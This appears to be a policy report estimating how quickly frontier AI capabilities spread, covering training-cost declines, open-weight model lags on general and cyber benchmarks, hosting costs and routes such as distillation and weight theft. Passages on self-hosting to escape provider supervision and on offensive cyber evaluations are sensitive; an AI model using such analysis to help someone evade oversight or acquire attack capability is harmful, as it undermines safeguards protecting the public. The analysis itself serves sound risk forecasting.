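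For GPT-4, released in March 2023, the evidence is weaker still. Its training cost is usually given as $100 million, a figure that appears in the headline of 3DTested's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* and is best treated as approximate. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a stronger model than the original GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3, 21 months after GPT-4 came out. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. At the $3 per chip-hour that nanochat's users pay, that run would cost $8.4 million.

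The formula gives the same amount, since $100 million divided by 4.11 to the power of 1.75 is $8.4 million. The match is this close partly by luck. At $2 an hour, the run would have cost $5.6 million, and the implied algorithmic gain would be a factor of 3.8 a year instead of 3. Some observers also doubt DeepSeek's numbers. If GPT-4's $100 million includes experiments while DeepSeek's hours cover only the final run, the comparison overstates the fall in cost.

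### The argument for 60 times a year

A small developer that copies an existing model has advantages the first developer lacked. It knows the goal is attainable, can read about the methods, and can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Its costs may therefore fall faster than a study of pre-training suggests. In late 2025 Aaron Scher, whose estimate Epoch AI includes in its review, tried to measure this rate of catching up directly.

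Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a dozen score levels, Scher picked out every model that reached the level with less training compute than any earlier model, then drew a line through their compute and release dates. The slope gives how much the compute needed to reach that level fell each year. A weighted average of the slopes was a 57-fold fall per year, and the median was 16-fold.

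With so few models at each level, a single wasteful one can produce an absurd slope. Josephson notes that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, eleven times as many as DeepSeek-V3, which matched or beat it five months later. That is a gain of more than 300-fold a year. The rate is so high because Meta used a great deal of compute on a fairly plain design, not because methods improved that much in five months. Epoch AI gives a more extreme example. GPT-5 matched xAI's Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute, which is a yearly gain of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold. Scher's own slopes ranged from 2 to 30,000.

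One critic argued that models like these accounted for the whole result. Scher reran the analysis without Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. The average fell to 44, the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew that objection.

Two others are harder to dismiss. Developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks, which raises scores more than ability. Many newer models also reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the compute from training to use. The critic still agreed that 3 times a year was too low for catching up, and predicted a fall of about 13 times over the following year at one score level. Scher's overall estimate was 20 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. Epoch AI settles on 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

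Here is the $100 million run again, with price-performance held at 1.37:

| Algorithmic gain a year | Where it comes from | Years to $1 million | Years to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Small-scale experiments | 5.9 | 11.7 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 16 | Scher's median | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 60 | Scher's weighted average | 1.0 | 2.1 |

A rate of 60 is hard to believe over more than a short period. It implies that by the time DeepSeek-V3 appeared, a model equal to GPT-4 should have cost about $45,000 to train. DeepSeek's final run cost nearly 200 times that. The comparison is a little unfair because DeepSeek was aiming higher than GPT-4, but that probably doesn't explain a factor of 200. For a large recent model, 10 is a better central figure, with 3 as the slow case. This means it takes about two to three years for the training run to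 fit a $1 million budget.

### Gains that appear only in large runs

The cost of training GPT-2 fell by a factor of 2.5 a year, including the effect of hardware improvements, but evidence from recent large models suggests much faster declines. This may be partly because some inventions greatly reduce the cost of large training runs but save little or nothing in small ones.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call these compute-dependent, and call an invention compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale. They measure both by compute-equivalent gain, the compute the old method needs for a given result divided by the compute the new one needs. From published results, they credit two compute-dependent inventions with large gains. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, gets 20 to 50, and mixture-of-experts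 designs, which use only part of the network for each word, get 7 to 11. The compute-independent inventions they reviewed mostly gain less than a factor of 2.

To test the distinction, they used a program called nanoGPT to train small copies of GPT-2 at two sizes, about 50 million and about 110 million parameters. They added one invention at a time and counted how many training steps the model needed to match the error of the unmodified version.

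| Change to the model | Expected to help | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | At any scale | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | At any scale | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | At any scale | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | At large scale | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | At large scale | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Layer normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, and rotary embeddings encode word order. Multi-query and sparse attention save memory or work when the model relates distant words to one another. In the smaller model their values were below 1, which means that training took more compute, and in the larger one they made roughly no difference.

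The results only partly fit the theory. Neither of the two large-scale inventions saved compute in the experiment. Their penalty only shrank at the larger size, so any benefit has to be inferred. The inventions that should have helped equally at any scale lost much of their value when the model doubled in size. Sanderson and colleagues also stopped each run after 50,000 steps, though a full run takes about 600,000, and they could not test mixture of experts at all. They tested only two model sizes, both tiny by current standards, which is too few to establish a trend.

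*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence. It compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, and found that the transformer's advantage grew steadily with compute. It also tested a small transformer with modern refinements removed. All the refinements together, including the change from the LSTM, had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10.

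Their measurements yield a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012 when extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is the trend value for notable models in 2023 and far below that year's largest runs. The transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI objects that the extrapolation spans five orders of magnitude of compute.

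If the result holds, it changes what the historical rate means for anyone trying to copy a current model. Gundlach and colleagues describe a case in which developers train the same mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute each year, without inventing anything new. The transformer's efficiency doesn't rise at all compared with an ordinary transformer, but it appears to rise by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as the runs get larger.

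A university copying a 2026 model is in the second position. That model is already a transformer, so its original cost reflects the transformer's savings. Only later methods and data can lower the cost further, and the past rate of 3 may overstate how fast they arrive.

GPT-2 was also a transformer, which may be why its cost fell more slowly than the formula predicts. Two other small-scale measurements agree with the GPT-2 result. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds that efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.6 a year with data and model size held fixed. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that combined each year's public model design with each year's public text collection, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. From 2019 to 2025, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better designs by a factor of 3.7.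 Measured together, they reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year.

None of these small experiments includes distillation or the later stages of training, which probably account for much of the faster catch-up that Scher measured. An estimate for a model of GPT-2's size should therefore use an algorithmic gain of 1.6 to 2. For a large recent model, a gain of 3 to 10 is more plausible if the small developer can train on the outputs of stronger models. If it can't, the lower end of that range is safer.

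Small developers may also learn of the most valuable inventions late. An invention that helps only larger models looks like a failure to anyone who can't afford to test it above 50 million parameters. The companies with the most compute will tend to find such inventions first, and everyone else has to wait until they publish.

### What a quoted training cost leaves out

Most published costs cover one successful run. The $73 for nanochat leaves out the experiments that taught Karpathy and other contributors which settings to use, and DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours leave out the trial runs before the final one. An organisation can skip much of this work only if it has a published recipe to repeat. If a laboratory with $1 million spends only a third of that budget on the final run, its wait at the standard rates grows from 3.3 to 4 years.

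Data and salaries are a bigger problem for this estimate, because their costs don't fall fourfold a year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and Surge AI, a company that sells training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025. A budget of $10,000 would pay an engineer for a few weeks at most. The 6.5-year figure for that budget therefore applies only to someone who gets the data and the recipe free and works unpaid. Hobbyists can rebuild GPT-2 this way because the code and text are free to download, but the data behind a current frontier model is mostly private.

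The compute figure for a distilled model can also leave out the compute used to train its teacher, the stronger model it learns from. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of Google's language model BERT for about 3% of the training compute, which was enough only because BERT had already been trained. Leaving out the teacher's compute is therefore reasonable only for a developer who has access to a stronger model.

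People also quote the cost of training a smaller model than the original. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes a run that produced the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters, while the full GPT-2 has 1,558 million. Comparing that $20 with the original $43,000 would greatly overstate how much the cost of training GPT-2 has fallen.

Finally, two models with the same score may not be equally good. Nanochat "beats GPT-2" on CORE, an average of 22 tests, but it might still be worse at something the tests leave out. In the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment, models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes medical papers, computer code and court opinions, scored worse than models trained on ordinary web pages, probably because the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in everyday English. Someone who wanted a model to read court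 opinions might still have preferred one trained on the Pile. An estimate of how fast a particular capability gets cheaper should therefore use a cheaper model's cost only if that model passes a test of that capability.

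## Measuring how far available models trail the best ones

Measuring the capability lag requires the release dates of open-weight and closed models and their scores on the same test. Unlike the other two lags, it can be measured without chip prices or a rate of algorithmic progress.

The usual method is to find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high as a given open-weight model, then count the months between the two releases. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a simple case from Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity ability. In October 2026 the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which scored 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April. GLM-5.3's score therefore fell between those of closed models from seven and six months earlier, which gives the lag of six to seven months that Barry reports.

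### What counts as a match

The result is sometimes less clear, because closed models improve in jumps and an open-weight model usually scores between two of them. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single number. That is above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Kimi K2.6 came out more than eight months after GPT-5 but only five months after Gemini 3 Pro.

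The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, wide enough to include the score of GPT-5.5, which came out three days later. A single model's score can support almost any lag from zero to eight months.

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, randomly resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated every model's score each time. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better by this test. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. It averaged six months when they required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright.

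The 5% rule is generous, since a model that loses 19 comparisons out of 20 still counts as level. That makes sense for someone preparing for misuse, who wants to know when a capability might already be available. The six-month figure is better for estimating when the public will probably have an equally good model.

Averaging the lag over days also gives a longer figure than comparing release dates, because the gap is smallest on the day an open-weight model comes out. It then grows by a day every day until the next one appears. Kimi K2.6 was five months behind Gemini 3 Pro when it came out and more than six months behind by the end of May.

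### Results for general ability

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models of any size trailed by 5 to 22 months. In October 2025 it put the average at three months on the ECI, and Edwards and Emberson found four in May 2026. A large part of the fall from the 2024 estimate must come from the change of method, because the three-month average covers January 2023 to October 2025, which includes the two years before that estimate came out. The figures therefore don't show that the lag collapsed and then recovered slightly.

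The rise from three months to four may not be real either. In points, the gap went from about 7 to 8, and the 90% confidence interval for the newer figure is 7 to 11.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finds longer lags. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April, about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

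CAISI combines its benchmarks using item response theory, which exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers. The method estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task together, so a model doesn't need to have taken every test. On CAISI's scale, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten:

odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

If one model is 200 points ahead of another, its odds of solving a task are about 3.2 times as high, so it will solve 76% of the tasks that the weaker model solves half the time.

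People sometimes use the gap between Chinese and American models to estimate how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, because the leading open-weight models now mostly come from China. Epoch AI puts the gap between the two countries at seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This isn't the same as the gap between open and closed models, because some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed, and some American ones, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, have published weights.

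### Results for cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has the most detailed measurements of any single field. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models on cybersecurity tasks since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, some suited to a technically minded beginner and others requiring up to ten years' experience. The second is a set of long exercises on simulated company networks. The main exercise has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

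On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the long exercises, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the July 2026 lag at four to seven months. Its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months. In a separate cyber assessment, CAISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, which is consistent with the short end of AISI's range.

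Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives scores but no lag in months. On the 32-step exercise, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 tasks, it scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The institutes' overall cyber rating for Kimi K3 is based on that benchmark alone, so it is much less certain than their ratings of other models.

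Average scores like these can hide the most important result. Kimi K3 did not achieve ExploitBench's most serious grade of result on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models averaged 20. Yet it finished the 32-step exercise in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the best closed models. Whether the capability had become commonly available in July depends on whether one success in ten is enough.

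eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports the developer's own scores for GLM-5.3. The model scored 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark, slightly above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model from June. On ExploitBench, it scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. Epoch AI's index, which draws on several benchmarks, puts GLM-5.3 just below the models from April, although CyberGym alone would suggest that it had caught up with Mythos 5.

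In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level on three new simulated networks, which have stronger defences than the earlier ones. Moonshot had published the weights in November, five months after Mythos 5 came out, and AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". According to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026), K3.1 Pro finished one of the networks in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. Neither model finished the hardest network. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%, so a test of this size can show that two models are roughly comparable but not which is better.

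| Date | Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models of any size | 5–22 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4–7 months |
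| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall and cyber | 6 and 4 months |
| October 2026 | Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, cyber | 5 months |

The measurements differ even on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI's range fell between 2025 and July 2026, while Epoch AI's general average rose slightly. Only a few leading open-weight models come out each year, so one strong release can reverse either trend.

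### Why the answers differ

DeepSeek V4 Pro's measured lag depends heavily on the test. It was five months behind the frontier on AISI's short tasks. On the long exercise, it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been at the cyber frontier even at its own release. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall lag at eight months.

Two models that look almost equal on short tasks can perform very differently on long ones, because errors accumulate. If a model gets each of 32 steps right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it will finish 72% of its attempts. At 95% per step, it will finish only 19%. AISI still treats its long exercises as the weaker evidence, because it has few of them and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular skill or because it loses track of the plan.

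An average over many subjects also hides differences between them. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which scored 58. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53. By that measure Kimi K3.1 Pro had nearly caught up with the best model in October, but in cybersecurity it matched a model from June. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

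Some of the cyber gap is deliberate. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured one part of the model's cyber ability and reduced it before releasing the weights. The Decoder suggests another cause for the gap in the weaker Kimi K3. A US official had accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models, and if the copied outputs mostly covered general knowledge and programming, Kimi K3 would have learned less about security. This is a hypothesis, but either explanation would make the general average a poor guide to a dangerous specialised capability.

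### Benchmarks that flatter open-weight models

The lag can look too short when developers tune models to public benchmarks, or when all the models score close to full marks. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5, a closed model two months older, show both problems.

| Benchmark | Availability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | Public | 98.6% | 100.0% |
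| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Public | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | Public | 75.3% | 81.0% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 41.7% | 78.0% |

The mathematics test leaves almost no room for a difference. GLM-5.2 is 6 points behind on the public software benchmark and 36 points behind on the private one, PortBench. PortBench may be harder, so tuning to the public benchmark may not explain the whole difference. But Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8, while CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Z.ai's comparison implies a coding lag of two months at most, and the PortBench result implies a lag of more than four.

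Epoch AI also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and warns that its four-month figure may be too low as a result. Comparisons between closed models can also mislead when scores are close to the maximum. Epoch AI says many of the first benchmarks used to compare GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview were too easy to reveal a large difference between them.

### Tests that underrate open-weight models

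Evaluators can also overestimate the lag if they fail to get the best performance out of an open-weight model. Getting that performance, which they call elicitation, can depend on details as small as the wording of the instructions. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for its mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it. AISI made no special effort to optimise the open-weight models in its July tests and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

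The measured lag also depends on the harness, the program that gives a model its tools, passes back the results and decides when to try again. Iozzo, in *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, found that open-weight models trailed Opus on the harder material but that a good harness closed most of the gap. If that holds more widely, a better harness can shrink a published lag without any new model.

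Most tests also limit how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may process, and this limit can greatly affect the result. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. For GPT-5.3 Codex, this length rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the testers gave the model 10 million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed.

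According to the same work, this task length has doubled every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. Going from 3.1 to 10.5 hours takes 1.76 doublings, so the larger allowance had the same effect as about ten months of progress, which is longer than nearly every lag in the table above. If a larger allowance helps open-weight and closed models equally, the lag between them stays the same. But if an open-weight model needs more tokens for the same work, a fixed allowance will stop it sooner and exaggerate its lag.

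Users have a limited budget rather than a fixed number of tokens. At the prices AISI quotes, a run of 100 million tokens costs $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so 71 DeepSeek runs cost about as much as one Opus run. Those extra attempts could make up for much of the lag on tasks that DeepSeek completes occasionally, but they don't help on tasks it can never do.

### Models that nobody outside has tested

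All these comparisons start from a closed model's release, although its capabilities existed once the developer finished training it. Edwards and Emberson note that leading companies do not always release their strongest models, so the best public model can trail the best one that exists. AISI chose Mythos 5 to represent the closed frontier of June 2026, but notes that it is not Anthropic's most capable model.

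If the dates are known, the lag can be corrected by adding the time between a model's completion and its release. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in September. The lag measured from release is five months, but the capability existed for eight months before the public could download it. The developer had the first three months to prepare, while outsiders could start only when they learned of the capability.

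The end date is just as easy to get wrong. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own API in October and published the weights in November, and AISI's results appeared in December. Counting from Mythos 5 in June, the lag for the same match is four, five or six months, depending on which of these dates is used. For unsupervised use, the correct end date is when the weights became available, so the lag is five months.

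### Who can run a downloaded model

Publishing the weights makes a model available only to people who have the hardware to run it. The main obstacle is memory, because the chips must hold all the weights at once to run the model at a useful speed. The memory needed, in bytes, is

parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 30 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up 30 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 60 billion bytes, or 60 gigabytes (GB). Storing each parameter in fewer bits, known as quantisation, reduces this in proportion.

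| Model size | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
| 320 billion parameters | 640 GB | 320 GB | 160 GB |
| 2.8 trillion parameters | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

These figures cover only the weights. The model also needs working memory, which grows with the length of the text it processes. Mixture-of-experts designs reduce computation but not memory use, because the chips still have to hold all the parameters.

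Quantisation can reduce accuracy. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits and reproduced Z.ai's scores on two benchmarks to check that the loss was small. This check is worth repeating at 4 bits, because a lag measured with the full model may not apply to a heavily compressed copy.

Epoch AI found that the best models people could run on a top gaming graphics card, which cost under $2,500, matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. One such card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 GB of memory. A 30-billion-parameter model fits comfortably at 4 bits per parameter, leaves only 2 GB of working memory at 8 bits, and doesn't fit at 16 bits.

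The range is wide because the lag varies between benchmarks. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a 33-billion-parameter model distilled from its much larger R1. It matched OpenAI's o1-mini, then four months old, on GPQA Diamond, and GPT-4o, then eight months old, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. Its data end in August 2025, and the figure may have changed since.

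A 320-billion-parameter model is too large for a home computer, but a small firm could run one. At 8 bits, it takes up half the memory of a server with eight 80 GB H100 chips. Nanochat's users pay $24 an hour for such a server, which comes to about $210,000 for a year of continuous use.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is much larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page. At 8 bits each, the parameters would fill the memory of 35 H100s. Running the model would therefore take five servers, which together cost $120 an hour, or about $1 million a year. A university could afford a few days for an experiment, but few individuals could afford to keep such a model running.

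Most people who want to use an open-weight model can avoid these costs by paying a hosting company for each token, since the company shares its hardware among many customers. AISI used the developers' advertised prices to compare costs in its July tests. The figures for short tasks cover only those that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Pair | Model | Run of 100 million tokens | Short task |
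|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and its match | Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| | GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and its match | Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

However, a hosting company can see what its customers do and could refuse to serve them. Someone who wants to avoid all supervision has to rent or own the hardware, and the $46 that a GLM-5.2 run costs would rent an eight-chip server for less than two hours.

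Cost estimates should also account for failed runs. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each successful run in AISI's December tests cost about $42. If failed runs cost as much, a model that succeeds in three out of ten attempts costs $140 per success, still far less than a human expert would charge for the same hours of work.

These prices fall quickly. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It attributes a factor of about 3 to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition between providers. At that rate, work that costs $46 today would cost between $5 and $9 in a year, and less than $1 in two and a half years.

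Prices fall only for a fixed level of ability. The newest open-weight models can cost as much as closed ones, and Willison notes that Moonshot charges the same for Kimi K3.1 Pro as OpenAI does for GPT-6.1 Sol. Someone with a small budget may therefore have to wait for a developer to publish the weights and then for the model to become cheap enough to use.

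## Estimating how long one capability will stay restricted

Measured lags come from capabilities that have already spread. To estimate how long a new capability will stay restricted, a forecaster has to work out how it could reach more people and which route is likely to be quickest.

### The routes by which a capability spreads

| Route | What sets the date | What the new users get |
|---|---|---|
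| Independent training | The next developer's budget and the falling cost of training | Full control, for that developer |
| Open-weight release | A decision by any developer that has the capability | Full control, for anyone with the hardware |
| Distillation | Access to a stronger model's outputs | Full control, for the student model's developer |
| Theft of weights | The owner's security and the thief's skill | Full control, for whoever holds a copy |
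| Paid access | A decision by a developer that has the capability | Use under the developer's supervision |

A capability stays restricted for a given group until the group can first get it by any route. If the concern is unsupervised use, paid access doesn't count as a route.

Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model with a new capability, and the cost of matching it falls by a factor of 13.7 a year (1.37 from hardware times 10 from algorithms). A small firm with $1 million could train its own version after 2.6 years. A rival with $200 million could do so after seven months, and if it published the weights, the small firm would have the capability then too. The date when the small firm gets the capability therefore depends on the budget of the richest developer willing to publish, rather than on the small firm's own training budget.

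Even that calculation can overestimate the wait, because a developer may already have most of what it needs. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2, and SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, cites the company's statement that both use the same base model. All the gains came from later stages of training, so Z.ai didn't have to pay to train a new base model.

When the dates are uncertain, the chance that at least one route succeeds is higher than the chance for any single route. Say a capability has a 60% chance of reaching the public within a year by open-weight release, 30% by distillation and 5% by theft. If the routes were independent, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.95 = 73%. They usually overlap, since a released model may have gained its abilities through distillation. With complete overlap the combined chance would be 60%, so the answer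 is between 60% and 73%.

Claude Mythos Preview shows that the routes can end at different times for different groups. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Anthropic held the model back on 7 April because it could find unknown flaws in software and write exploits, programs that attack through those flaws. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later, and Epoch AI mentions critics who consider it equal to Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Supervised access widened more slowly, from a small group of organisations in April to a security product offering the successor model on 21 August, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 a week after that. The wait was about two weeks for a leading competitor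 and between four and five months for most other people.

### Why large developers get there first

Pilz and colleagues use their access and performance effects to explain who reaches a capability first. In a numerical example, a large developer spends $1 billion on a training run, a mid-sized company $10 million and an individual $10,000. The cost of a run that produces "Capability X" has just fallen to $1 billion and keeps falling by a factor of 4.11 a year, the slower rate from the training-cost estimates.

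Through the access effect, the company gets X after 3.3 years and the individual after 8.1. But by the time the company has X, the performance effect means that the large developer's $1 billion buys a run that would originally have cost $100 billion. If the large developer has also doubled its spending every year, its run is nearly ten times larger again. By then the large developer may have found Capability Y, which the company would also have to wait for.

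Pilz and colleagues conclude that large developers will usually encounter dangerous capabilities first, so their testing and release decisions deserve the most scrutiny. The events of April 2026 fit this, since both models that made the jump in cyber ability came from leading American companies. But a developer's model can have a dangerous capability without the developer noticing. Pilz and colleagues point out that some capabilities may be discovered only after a model is widely available, when access to them is no longer restricted.

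The lead also matters less once extra performance stops being useful. Software has read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget now brings almost no benefit on that task, and small developers have caught up.

### Do small developers converge on the frontier?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that something similar will happen to language models in general. They compare a "meek" developer, who spends $1,000 on training every year, with a large one whose spending starts at the same level and grows by a factor of 3.57 a year. Both benefit equally from better hardware (a factor of 1.4 a year) and better algorithms (2.8). A scaling law turns each developer's effective compute *C* into a loss, the model's error at predicting text:

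*L* = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can remove. The meek developer's effective compute grows by 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 a year and the large developer's by 3.92 × 3.57 = 14.0. The gap between their losses after *t* years is therefore

gap = 1070 × [(3.92ᵗ × *C*₀)^(−0.155) − (14.0ᵗ × *C*₀)^(−0.155)]

where *C*₀ is the compute that both start with, about 10²⁰ FLOP. The gap grows at first, because the large developer improves faster. It peaks when

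*t* = ln[ln(14.0) / ln(3.92)] / (0.155 × ln 3.57) = 3.3 years

and then shrinks towards zero as both approach the floor. The date of the peak depends heavily on the scaling law. With an older one, whose exponent is 0.057 instead of 0.155, it comes after nine or ten years.

On the same assumptions, however, small developers wait longer as time goes on. The meek developer needs 1.93 × *t* years to reach the loss that the large developer reaches in *t* years. The last column of the table gives the difference.

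| Years since the start | Meek developer's loss above the floor | Large developer's loss above the floor | Gap | Meek developer's wait for the large developer's present level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 3.1 years |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 9.3 years |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 18.6 years |

So the models become more alike while the time between them grows by about eleven months a year. How long a capability stays restricted then depends on whether the small remaining differences in loss still produce new capabilities. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether they do. They note that a tiny difference in loss can hide a large difference in ability, for example when only a few words of a text require arithmetic, and that reinforcement learning may teach models skills that human text doesn't contain.

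A follow-up from the same group at MIT, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, shows that the answer depends on the measure. They call a measure of performance *P* "meek" if the difference between two developers disappears in the long run even though one's compute grows faster:

*P*(*b*ᵗ*C*₀) − *P*(*a*ᵗ*C*₀) → 0 for all growth rates *b* > *a* > 1

Every measure with an upper limit passes this test, because both developers eventually get close to the limit. Exam scores are therefore meek. A measure without an upper limit passes, under mild conditions, only if it grows more slowly than log(log *C*), which is extremely slow. The length of task that a model can complete is therefore not meek if it keeps rising as a power of compute, as it has so far. The same models can converge on one measure but not on another. Chess programs on cheap phones can beat the world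 champion, so they now win against humans about as often as the best programs do, but they would still lose to those programs.

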